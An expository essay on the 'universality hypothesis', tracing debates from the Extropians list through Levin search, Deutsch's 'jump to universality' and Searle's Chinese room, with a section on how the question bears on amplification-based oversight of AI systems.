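# The universality threshold: can a capable enough agent solve any relevant task, given enough time?

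## What the hypothesis says

According to the universality hypothesis, an agent (a person, animal, team or machine) above some level of capability can solve any relevant task if it works for long enough. An agent below that level can't solve some of those tasks, however long it works.

Suppose a dog, a ten-year-old child and a group of educated adults each have a billion years to work out quantum physics, and none of them ages, dies or gives up. If they had only an afternoon, all of them would fail. As far as anyone can tell, the adults would fail only for lack of time, since people did work out quantum physics, building on a few centuries of mathematics and experiment. The dog would fail for some other reason, because nobody expects it to be closer to the theory in its billionth year than in its first. An ordinary child grows into an adult, but it isn't obvious whether a child who stayed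 ten for a billion years would be like a slow adult or stuck like the dog.

Let t(A, x) be the time that agent A needs to solve task x, with t(A, x) = ∞ if A never solves x. A is *universal* over a class of tasks T if t(A, x) is finite for every x in T. The definition sets no upper limit on this time, so A may need a minute for one task and longer than the age of the universe for another. If there is a task in T that A never solves, A is not universal over T, even if it solves all the others quickly. The *universality threshold*, if it exists, is the level of capability at which agents become universal over T.

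The dog example comes from an exchange in October 2002 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. In *Universality of Human Intelligence*, Lee Corbin (2002) called an entity "universally intelligent" if it could understand anything, given enough time. He thought that most adults and some children qualify, and that people cross the threshold at around age 14 or 16, when they learn to condense the results of earlier thinking into sentences and then think with those sentences. His test case was whether any human being could *eventually* understand a theoretical result known to vastly superhuman aliens. Eugen Leitl (2002) replied the same day that a dog would not invent quantum physics even if it had a billion years, and nor would a monkey. He added that there was nothing special about present-day humans either. He argued that the human brain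 has barely changed in 50,000 years and that most of the change now happens outside people's heads.

Leitl's dog is consistent with Corbin's claim, because Corbin spoke of a watershed and so expected some creatures to fall short of it. The remark about brains is the stronger objection. If writing, schools and instruments account for most of the difference between a Stone Age hunter and a physicist, then a civilisation might be universal, but it is less clear whether any one person in it is.

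### Tasks, time and means

The definition leaves three things open, and people who disagree about universality have often filled them in differently.

The first is the class of tasks, T. Almost any agent is universal over a small enough class, but no agent is universal if T includes a task that no procedure can solve. Corbin's class was everything that an entity could understand. Anders Sandberg (2002) pointed out in the same discussion that understanding something usually means representing it well enough to predict it, and to predict how it will interact with other things, "at some suitable level of resolution". A meteorologist understands a storm at the resolution of fronts and pressure systems but will never understand it molecule by molecule. Corbin's definition doesn't specify a resolution, so it doesn't settle whether this counts as a failure of universality.

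Later writers narrowed the class to "relevant" tasks. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Chi Nguyen (2020) gave two examples of what this might include, solving AI safety and being as strong as any unsafe AI that people could ever build. The first is a single hard research problem, but the scope of the second depends on what the strongest possible unsafe AI could do, which nobody yet knows.

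If any finite time counts as enough, the hypothesis allows enormous delays. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) gives an example. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem (a statement about whole-number powers that went unproved for over 350 years) in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone with an IQ of 160 could do in 100 years what the first person does in one, and that each further drop of 20 points, to 140 and then to 120, multiplies the time by 100 again. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years. Zhu offered the calculation to show how poor our intuitions are about such long periods, and it does that well. It is weaker as an argument for universality, because each step assumes that some finite amount of work at the lower level can replace a year at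 the higher one, and anyone who doubts the hypothesis will deny this for at least one step.

A stricter reading requires that the agent be not much slower than the best available solver. If t\*(x) is the time that the best solver for task x needs, then A must satisfy t(A, x) ≤ k · t\*(x), with the same moderate number k for every task in T. Zhu's patient mathematician, who is a million times slower than the one with an IQ of 180, meets the looser reading but fails any useful version of the stricter one. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, make the same distinction for machines. A brute-force search is certain to find a solution, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the solution's length. They therefore see speed as the core difficulty, and ask whether one general solver could handle any unseen task nearly as efficiently as a solver built for that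 task alone.

The last open question is what the agent may use. Almost everyone allows notes. In a follow-up message, Corbin said he had forgotten to mention the "absolutely key role" of language, which lets a thinker pack earlier results into manageable chunks and write them down. A participant in the online discussion *why do people think humans are stupid* similarly argued that the ideas no human can fully grasp seem to be the ones too large for working memory, and that people get around this limit with pen and paper or a laptop.

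Allowing a person to use a laptop changes the claim more than allowing a pen does. A person who may use any tool could build an AI system much cleverer than any human and copy out its answers, which would make "humans can solve it" true of everything the machine can solve. The same problem arises even without a machine. A simple processor with endless memory and time is computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), also replying to Corbin, observed that such a processor can simulate a mind that understands something, although the processor itself lacks the patterns of thought that make up the understanding. A person who worked through the same program by hand, one step at a time, would be in the processor's position. This person would satisfy a claim about producing answers but may have understood nothing, and Corbin's claim was about understanding.

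Experiments also matter, and no amount of thinking can replace them. The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a reasoner with only four images could not discover gravity, even in infinite time, because the images do not contain enough information. The adults in the opening example would have a similar problem if they spent their billion years in a sealed room. They would need spectra, hot ovens and radioactive samples, or at least someone else's records of them. A fair comparison between two agents must therefore give both the same access to the world, so that the result does not reflect a difference in access.

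The hypothesis could also allow the agent to change itself. Leitl expected that immortal people would gradually redesign their own bodies and brains rather than stay unchanged for a billion years, and that may well be right. But the final agent would then be a different agent from the original, so its success would show only that the original could *become* universal. Letting the agent work with copies of itself raises separate questions, which matter most for the AI proposals described below.

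### Universal agents, a threshold, and people

One can accept that some agents are universal over a given class of tasks and still deny that there is a sharp threshold, or that humans are past it. Writers on the subject often argue for all three claims at once.

A long series of AI programs had learned for a while and then stopped improving, and some researchers had concluded that a machine that improves itself without limit is impossible in principle. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit", and called that level universality. He used the comparison of a young animal that eats in nibbles and a large one that eats in gulps. Given enough time, the young one could eat all the same food.

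Hall's version requires the agent to keep getting better at learning, whereas Corbin's requires it to understand things, which it might do without changing much. Hall also said that the ability to build an equal is not sufficient. If people create an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI can do the same in turn, it does not follow that either can keep improving without bound.

Hall also set processing speed aside. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run a thousand times faster than a person. It could read a book with full comprehension in a second and get through a college course in ten minutes. Hall admitted that it is difficult not to think of such a system as strictly more powerful than a human. But if the person it is modelled on gets permanently stuck on some task, the system will get stuck on it too,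 after less time.

Hall thought that a universal level exists, and his most persuasive example was the scientific community. He was less sure that humans reach it, and suggested that the average individual may fall just short. Zhu reports that Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose proposals the FAQ explains, takes a more generous view, in which chimpanzees are not universal reasoners but most humans past some threshold of intelligence are. The physicist David Deutsch has argued for a similar view of human minds in his books.

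Suppose that capability forms a single scale, on which a more capable agent can always solve everything that a less capable one can. Then if one agent is universal, every agent above it is universal too, so a threshold must exist. People disagree about whether agents just below it would fail at a few odd tasks or at most of the relevant tasks.

The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* takes the second view, arguing by analogy with computers that general intelligence arrives all at once. A system that can run any program can model any other such system, but one that falls "just short" of the requirement cannot, and the two differ in kind. If minds are like this, a small gain in capability at the right point lets an agent solve all the remaining tasks; otherwise, each gain adds only some of them.

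A writer replying in the discussion of whether humans are stupid challenges the first picture by asking whether people with an IQ of 70 can also grasp anything given enough time. The writer then asks the same about 80 and 90, and finally asks at what number this suddenly becomes true and why ten points fewer would not be enough. This is a good question, but it does not show that there is no such number. A rocket's speed also varies smoothly, yet a rocket that leaves the Earth's surface at slightly under 11.2 kilometres per second (ignoring the air) falls back, while one that leaves at slightly over never returns. An equation explains why the rocket's threshold is at that speed, but nobody has supplied one for minds. Defenders of a sharp threshold rely instead on the analogy, which shows only that sharp thresholds of this kind can exist.

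### Why the question matters for training AI

People commonly train AI systems by judging their behavior and rewarding what they approve of. The *overseer* is the person or system that does the judging, during training or later use. This works as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad, which becomes difficult when the system is more capable than the overseer. Suppose such a system proposes a new drug, with supporting reasoning that no chemist can follow. The overseer can approve the drug without understanding it, or reject it and lose whatever good it might have done.

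If human judgement can be extended without limit, a third option is to put in more human effort until the reasoning becomes clear. Christiano framed the issue this way in *Towards formalizing universality*. He thought that the prospects of his approach to oversight, as AI systems grow more powerful, probably depend on whether enough people can handle reasoning of any complexity, or whether there are kinds of reasoning "that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand".

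No overseer has a billion years, so Christiano proposes replacing one very patient reasoner with many ordinary ones. In *amplification*, many runs of a limited agent work together to act as a more capable one. Nguyen explains this with the example of Rosa, who faces a task too large for her memory and her lifetime. Rosa can hand parts of the task to copies of herself, and they can hand smaller parts to further copies, until each part is small enough for one Rosa to solve directly. The copies then pass their answers back up, and the Rosa at each level combines the answers she receives. The idealised and possibly infinite version of this arrangement is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human can put questions to copies of the same human, and each copy can do the same. Zhu describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic after thinking about it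 for an arbitrarily long time.

Nobody could run HCH, because the number of copies grows too fast. The practical scheme is *iterated amplification*. A small team of copies of an AI system works on tasks that are too hard for one copy. A new, faster system then learns, under the team's oversight, to do alone what the team did together. Copies of the new system then form the next team, and the process repeats. The hope is that the team always remains more capable than the system it judges, although no single member is.

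According to Nguyen, the optimism about HCH rests on the intuition that at least some humans are above a "universality threshold", so that they could solve any relevant task given enough time. The wording is Nguyen's. Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of Nguyen's guide, and Nguyen says that this is not an endorsement.

The loose reading of "enough time" is of little use for oversight. Christiano wants AI systems that are safe and competitive, and Nguyen reports Christiano's estimate that a safe system would have to be about 90 per cent as efficient as its unsafe rivals. That standard applies to the fast system that comes out of training, not to HCH, but the team that judges the fast system must also finish its work with a manageable amount of resources. Christiano therefore says he is mostly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they have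 to understand. Such an overseer would need to be at least as well informed as any simpler computation, a property he calls "ascription universality".

Even if one person is universal, a team might not be. Rosa with a billion years can remember her work from the last century and gradually build up a feel for the whole problem, but a tree of Rosas, each with an ordinary life span and a small piece of the task, might never develop that feel. Nguyen therefore lists two ways HCH could fall short. There may be no universal way of reasoning, or there may be one that HCH cannot carry out. Nguyen points out that nine people cannot complete a pregnancy in one month, and suggests that writing poetry or finding a mathematical proof may also be hard to divide.

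## What exhaustive search can and cannot solve

The universality hypothesis is almost trivially true if any finite time counts as enough and someone can check whether a proposed answer is right. An agent with no insight can write down each possible answer in turn, check it, and stop at the first that passes, though this can take a very long time.

The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956, John McCarthy called a problem "well-defined" if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. Such a test is called a *verifier*. McCarthy allowed the test to run forever on a wrong answer, so a machine that finished each test before starting the next could get stuck on one. His machine instead gives the first few candidates a few steps each, then returns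 to them with more steps and adds further candidates. Every correct candidate eventually gets enough steps to be confirmed, so the machine finds a solution to any well-defined problem that has one.

McCarthy compared exhaustive search to looking for a proof by checking "all possible English essays" in some order. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), he recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even at the time.

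### Running any program

An agent that searches in this way must be able to follow instructions. The standard model of following instructions is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Some Turing machines are computationally universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine. Given a description of the other machine and its input, they carry out the same computation and produce the same output.

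A person who can apply a table of rules without mistakes and never runs out of paper can do the same, and so can a laptop with unlimited storage. A dog cannot, because nobody can get it to follow the table. An ordinary laptop falls slightly short because some computations need more memory than it has, a limit that a commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* pointed out for processors in general.

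The universality threshold for exhaustive search is low. On the loose reading of "enough time", anyone who can reliably follow a page of instructions is universal over the class of well-defined problems that have solutions. That probably includes the ten-year-old who stays ten for a billion years. But Corbin required understanding, which this kind of search does not provide.

### Levin's universal search

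Some orders of search are much better than others. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin stated without proof, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, that every search problem with quickly checkable solutions has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. Levin recalled in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2021) that his mentor Andrey Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in another result in the 1973 paper.

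Levin's algorithm searches through programs instead of answers. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it as running all programs in parallel. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a share 2^(−l(p)) of the running time, so each extra bit halves its share. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1. Whenever a program produces an output, the verifier checks it. The search depends on this check because most programs produce useless output or never stop.

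A single processor can get the same effect by taking turns. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out the steps:

1. Start with a budget of B = 2 steps.
2. Run each program of length up to log₂ B for B × 2^(−l(p)) steps, and check any output.
3. If no output is correct, double B and go back to step 2.

Each round repeats the computation of earlier rounds, but because the budget doubles every time, the repetition multiplies the total work by only a small constant.

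Suppose a program p finds a solution and checks it in t steps. The search gives p a share 2^(−l(p)) of the time, so p finishes after the whole search has run for about 2^(l(p)) × t steps. A three-bit program that needs 10 steps gets an eighth of the time and finishes by step 80. For a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need some 40,000 years for each step of that program.

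The table shows how long that machine would search for programs that need a million steps.

| Length of the program | Factor 2^(l(p)) | Search time at 10^18 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10^6 | a millionth of a second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |

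The slowdown factor depends on the program but not on the problem it is solving. If a 100-bit program can solve every puzzle of a certain kind, Levin search will be 2^100 times slower than that program on easy and hard puzzles alike. Levin search is optimal in the sense that this factor stays constant, but the factor is so large that nobody uses the search in this form.

### How learning shortens the search

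The programs in the table each take a million steps to run and differ only in how long they take to find. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of prediction by short programs, had the idea that an agent can use experience to shorten the search, by giving shorter codes to methods that have worked before. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* develops this idea. For example, a mathematician who often uses the same chain of steps gives it a name, such as "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality", and is then more likely to try it on the next problem.

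Achille and Soatto apply this to language models, which choose their words partly at random, so their running time is hard to define. Suppose a hidden string of n bits can be found only by trial and error. A machine that guesses the first k bits and then tries every possibility for the rest takes about 2^(n−k) steps when it succeeds, but its guess is right only once in 2^k attempts. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful run by its probability, which gives about 2^n here however many bits the machine guesses. They call the smallest such ratio the "proper time" of the task.

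On this measure, an improbable line of reasoning costs as much to find as a long program. If a model gives a solution h a probability of 2^(−l), the search takes 2^l times as long as writing h out. Training on data D helps by making h more probable. If l(h) is the code length before training and l(h|D) the length after it, then

log₂ (speed-up) = l(h) − l(h|D).

The right-hand side is the number of bits of information that the data and the solution share, as measured by the model. Achille and Soatto say that the theorem follows by simple algebra once proper time is defined, so most of the work is in showing that the definition is sensible. Ten useful bits, perhaps a hint of a few words, cut a 1,000-hour search to about an hour. If training shortens the code of the 100-bit program in the table to 40 bits, the search takes a second instead of 40 billion years.

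How much there is to learn depends on the world that produced the data. If a simple process generates both the training data and the new tasks, the speed-up has a fixed ceiling, because past examples can only teach the agent about that process, and a simple process has little to teach. Real text seems to be different. According to an empirical regularity called Hilberg's law, the information that two neighbouring stretches of text share keeps growing with their length n, in proportion to n^β for some β between 0 and 1. Achille and Soatto generalise this law to stretches of unequal length and assume that the generalised law holds. They then derive that training on n tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a solution of length T a speed-up whose logarithm is

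T^β − βT / n^(1−β).

Longer solutions therefore gain more from training, but that gain requires more data. With β at about 0.8, Achille and Soatto's figure for natural language, a solution of 10,000 tokens needs about 100,000 training tokens. They call this a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch. The derivation assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the training data, and that the learner recognises and stores every useful fact the first time it appears. It also assumes a verifier throughout.

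If "enough time" means unlimited time with no penalty for using it, their results imply that an agent has no reason to learn. It could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, and would gain nothing from studying the game. Achille and Soatto call such an agent a "savant". It has acquired no strategy that would help with the next task, so a perfect score with unlimited time is not evidence of insight.

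Whether a language model can be a universal solver depends partly on how many steps it can take before it answers. A model uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, so if it has to answer at once, it cannot take more steps on a harder problem. Writing out intermediate reasoning first, called a *chain of thought*, gives it more steps and somewhere to keep partial results. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed transformers, the design behind most language models. They showed under idealised assumptions that if the number of intermediate steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

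This theorem concerns what a model could compute with some choice of its internal numbers. It does not show that training finds those numbers, or that any existing model can carry out a long computation without error. Achille and Soatto prove a related result in the other direction, that an optimal universal solver must be able to run any program. They call it "hotly debated" whether current language models can do so, and note that the answer depends on the setting and on whether the model has tools or external memory.

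### What no amount of time removes

Exhaustive search finds a solution if one exists, but it can't always establish that there is none. Consider the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 29 in whole numbers, which may be negative. A search soon finds 3, 1 and 1. If the right-hand side is 31, the same search runs forever, but a short proof shows that there is no solution. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so three cubes can't add up to 31, which leaves a remainder of 4. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, and Levin lists this among the classical unsolvable problems.

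The best-known proof of this type shows that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. An agent whose steps a program could imitate cannot solve this problem either, however long it works.

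More time can't supply missing facts either, as in the earlier example of the reasoner with only four images. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* contrasts such cases with the task of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, where the map contains everything one needs. Trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe has existed, but more time would eventually be enough. (The essay overstates the difficulty when it suggests that an exact answer always takes this much work. Specialists have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by cleverer methods.)

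There may also be no verifier. McCarthy noted that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, for example when answers can be more or less satisfactory and nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether the current one could be improved. Most practical questions are like this. No test confirms that a constitution is the best one available, and a company can keep improving a bridge design as long as it has the money. An imperfect verifier can be worse than none, because an exhaustive search stops at the first output that passes the test, and it may well reach a short wrong answer that passes before a longer correct one.

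Exhaustive search can sometimes work without checking answers. Hutter constructed an algorithm that searches for proofs that a program meets a formal specification, and runs the fastest program it has so far proved correct. For large enough problems, it is only about five times slower than the fastest program with a provable and quickly computable time bound. This covers tasks such as multiplying large tables of numbers, where checking a result may take about as long as computing it. But the time the algorithm spends searching for proofs doubles with every bit of the proof it needs. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, the bound on that time exceeds 10^300 steps. Someone must also first write down exactly what counts as a solution, and Hutter says the theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

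Many tasks also have a deadline. If task x must be done by time d(x), the agent has to satisfy t(A, x) ≤ d(x). A perfect forecast of tomorrow's storm fails this condition if it arrives next week. Achille and Soatto similarly argue that an animal may do better to remember roughly how fast a feather falls than to derive the answer from physics, if the derivation would take too long to be useful.

### Agents that must act

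In all these examples, a failed attempt only wastes time. An agent that acts in the world may not get another try, so it matters how reliable it can be across all the goals it might be given. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that agents of a certain kind cannot maintain any fixed standard of reliability across all those goals.

Lu and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state 4, then eventually state 7", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. An agent meets the standard δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, for instance, it must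 be at least half as likely to achieve each goal as the best possible agent. Lu and colleagues show that for any δ between 0 and 1, however undemanding the standard, the agent falls short on some goal.

If an agent is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete each sub-goal, and these chances multiply, it is less than half as likely as the best agent to complete 69 sub-goals in a row.

Lu and colleagues' proposition is narrower than their summary of it, which is that general agents are not universal. It excludes optimal agents, which meet every standard by definition. It covers only agents that never act at random and that choose each action from the current state and the goal, with no memory of what they have done. This is a serious handicap when the goal is a sequence, because the agent can't tell which sub-goals it has completed unless the state records it. The goals may also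 be of any depth. Since nearly everyone who discusses universality allows the agent to take notes, the proposition does not refute the hypothesis. It does suggest that "every goal" is too large a class of tasks for an agent with a fixed and imperfect policy.

### A stronger form of the hypothesis

If blind search is enough to satisfy the hypothesis, we learn little about minds from it. The founding document of AI research, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the method of trying all possible answers and noted that "to exclude it one must have some criterion for efficiency of calculation".

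The stricter reading given earlier, which compares the agent with the best solver for each task, supplies such a criterion, but the comparison should be with a solver that handles a whole family of tasks, such as all puzzles of one kind. McCarthy observed that a machine that always outputs the same constant is very fast on any problem whose answer is that constant. The best solver for a single task is therefore a program that already contains the answer and prints it, and no agent that has to work out the answer can match it.

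The stronger form then says that, above some level of capability, an agent A satisfies

t(A, x) ≤ k · t(B, x)

for every task x in every relevant family, where B is any solver for the whole family that has the same information as A, and where the same moderate number k serves for all the families. Levin search satisfies the inequality for each family taken separately, with k = 2^(l(p)), but k then doubles with every extra bit in the best program, so no moderate number will do for all of them. How demanding this is also depends on which solvers B may be. A person overseeing an AI system needs to keep up with that system, and has no need to match every program that could exist.

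One could instead require the agent to understand its solutions, as Corbin did. The agent would have to explain why a solution works and use it on related tasks, which a savant cannot do. This overlaps with requiring the agent to beat blind search, because on Achille and Soatto's account it can do that only if it already has information about the solution. But a person working through a fast program by hand could beat blind search without understanding the solution, and so could a group.

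Nobody knows how small k could be, even for machines. The theory of optimal search ignores constant factors, but Levin doubts that they must be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" and yet people have proved Fermat's last theorem, so our brains probably have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in. Because each wasted bit doubles the search time, these methods would need a very economical way of representing ideas. Levin sees a sign of this in people's wide agreement about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but he admits that this is "just a feeling". He leaves open the mathematical question of whether a fully general search problem has an algorithm that no other can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite subset of cases.

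## Whether human minds are past the threshold

People who think that humans are universal usually mean more than that a patient person could find answers by blind search. They mean that people can come to understand anything that any mind can understand. They rarely set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these four premises:

1. Whatever can be understood can be expressed as a computation.
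2. A human with pen, paper and enough time can follow any computation.
3. Following a computation in the right way amounts to understanding what it is about.
4. Memory and speed are the only limits that remain, and tools remove them.

If all four are true, an alien or a machine might understand things sooner than people do, but it could never understand anything that people couldn't eventually understand.

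### Computing by hand

Support for premise 1 comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Wolfram thought this would hold if physical systems contain a limited amount of information in a given space and transmit it at a limited rate. Brains are physical systems, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate whatever happens in a brain when its owner understands something. In Naval's interview *Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch describes the principle as the discovery that "computation is physically universal", but nobody has proved it. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that mathematical insight depends on processes that no computer can simulate, though few of his colleagues agree. If Penrose is right, people have an ability that computers lack, so the argument would need a different first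 step, but people would be no less capable than it claims.

Premise 2 is close to the original meaning of the word "computer", which was a person who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing modelled his imaginary machine on such a person in 1936. Real people make mistakes, however, and someone who slips once in a thousand steps has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 without a slip. They would have to check their work along the way, which takes longer but is possible as long as the checks catch most of the slips.

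It is less clear that everyone can do this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether "the village idiot" could come up with the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. Patel pointed out that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, and said that people at this level can't add up a bank deposit slip. But according to the survey's 1993 report, many of them could, and a quarter of the group were immigrants who may still have been learning English. Deutsch's general view is that healthy people differ in what they know and care about, but their brains could all learn the same things. We can't tell from the survey whether he is right, because it measured what people could do that day, not what they could have learned in a thousand years. However, some people have such severe intellectual disabilities that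 no teacher has got them to follow a page of rules, so premise 2 is doubtful as a claim about all humans, though safe as a claim about many.

### From following to understanding

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection to premise 3 in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the man follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker might have written. He has no idea what the conversation is about. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

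Many philosophers reply that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This may rescue the idea that a computer could understand things, but it doesn't help the argument for human universality. If the rule book simulates an alien physicist's brain, the man is like Yudkowsky's processor, which can run a mind that understands something the processor doesn't.

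This is why premise 3 includes the words "in the right way". A student working through a proof may at first check each line without seeing its point. Later she notices that several lines serve one purpose, names it, and begins to see why the proof works. If people can always do this, they can come to understand any computation they can follow. But then premise 3 assumes that every computation worth understanding can be broken into ideas a human can form, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. Without that assumption, the premise is false, because Searle's man follows the rules perfectly without understanding Chinese.

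Mathematics already has results that people can check but nobody can explain. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue without giving one colour to all three numbers in any trio such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They also showed that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, with a proof that took up about 200 terabytes. A person who read the proof at 1,000 characters a minute, without sleeping, would need about 380,000 years, and would probably still not understand why the limit is 7,824.

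A defender of universality can answer that there may be nothing more to know. If the result holds only because every one of a vast number of colourings fails, an alien mathematician has no deeper insight into it than we do. This is a good answer, but a limited one. Refuting human universality would take an explanation that is short and illuminating to some other mind but that people could never understand, however long they studied it. Nobody has produced one, and it is hard to say how anyone would recognise it.

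### Deutsch's jump to universality

Deutsch defends human universality at length in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument begins with other kinds of system, which people or evolution improved gradually for some limited purpose until one more small improvement made the system able to do everything in its domain. Deutsch calls this a "jump to universality".

Number systems are his simplest example. With tally marks, a shepherd needs a thousand strokes to record a thousand sheep. Roman numerals are shorter, but the largest standard symbol is M, for a thousand, so a million takes either a thousand Ms or a new symbol, and larger numbers eventually require more new symbols. In the system that Indian mathematicians developed, a digit's value depends on its place, so ten symbols are enough for every whole number. Its first users wanted it for ordinary arithmetic, but it could also represent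 numbers that nobody yet had a reason to think about. Alphabets have a similar advantage over picture writing. As Fourmilab explains in its 2011 review of the book, an alphabet can spell any word made from its sounds, including words that nobody has invented yet.

Computers came close to this jump a century before anyone built a universal one. In the 1820s Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to calculate and print mathematical tables. An operator would set it up for each table by turning cogs. Babbage realised that punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns on Jacquard looms, could do this instead. He then saw that if the machine could also punch new cards and choose which card to read next, it would no longer be limited to tables. The resulting design, the Analytical Engine, had much the same parts but would have been able to run any program. He never completed it.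 Ada Lovelace, a mathematician who worked with him, realised that such a machine could also do algebra and compose music.

Deutsch thinks that every jump of this kind needs error correction, and that this is why they all happen in digital systems, which use a fixed set of separate values. Suppose people take turns copying a ten-centimetre stick, each working from the previous copy, and each copy comes out a millimetre longer than the last. The hundredth copy will be 20 centimetres long. If the copiers know that every stick must be a whole number of centimetres, each can trim 10.1 centimetres back to 10, and the hundredth copy will be as good as the first. Speech works the same way. A listener takes an imperfect sound as the nearest of the few dozen sounds in the language, and can repeat the word without passing on the imperfection. The genetic code, which Deutsch regards as the earliest of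 these jumps, is also digital, and the same code can specify a yeast cell or a human being.

According to Deutsch, the human mind made its own jump when people became "universal explainers". He defines an explanation as an account of what is there and how it works, and a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. Fourmilab gives the example of a myth about quarrelling gods that predicts exactly the same motions as Newton's laws. The gods explain nothing, because they could be replaced with different gods without making the predictions worse, whereas changing Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration would spoil the predictions.

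People find good explanations by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses. A guess doesn't have to be right the first time, because people can find its errors and make a better one. They can also criticise their methods of criticism. Deutsch sees no point at which this process has to stop. He concludes that people can explain anything that can be explained, and can bring about any change that the laws of physics allow, once they know how.

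Deutsch can use this picture to answer Leitl's remark that human brains have barely changed in 50,000 years. On his account, the brains were good enough all along, but most societies discouraged new ideas and punished people who criticised old ones. Progress was fast only where people tolerated criticism, as they did for a while in ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence, and as they have across much of the world since the Enlightenment.

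Deutsch's theory is a better basis for premise 3 than the picture of a person following rules, because his explainers produce ideas of their own. Its weak point is the step from numbers and computers to explanations. One can prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number because everyone agrees on what the whole numbers are, and Turing could prove that one machine can imitate all the others because he had defined the machines. Nobody has a comparable definition of all possible explanations, so a similar theorem about explanations can't yet be proved. Error correction doesn't close this gap, because it lets people discard bad guesses but doesn't guarantee that they will ever make the right one.

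### What people could do through machines

Premise 4 is that tools can make up for whatever memory and speed people lack. Patel told Deutsch that he disagreed, and his objection has some merit. A notebook can hold a million facts, but its owner has to look them up one at a time. Some discoveries seem to require holding many facts in mind at once, so that an unexpected connection between two of them stands out. Looking facts up faster wouldn't let the owner do this. A device could notice the connections by itself, but it would then be doing part of the understanding.

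Fourmilab's summary of Deutsch counts scientific instruments, computers and "perhaps our own intellectually transcendent descendents" as tools. With those descendants included, the claim is no longer about what people can understand, as in the case of the person who copies out a cleverer machine's answers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished what a mind can do by itself from what it can do by building other minds. He described three forms a mind far beyond ours might take. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or machine. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

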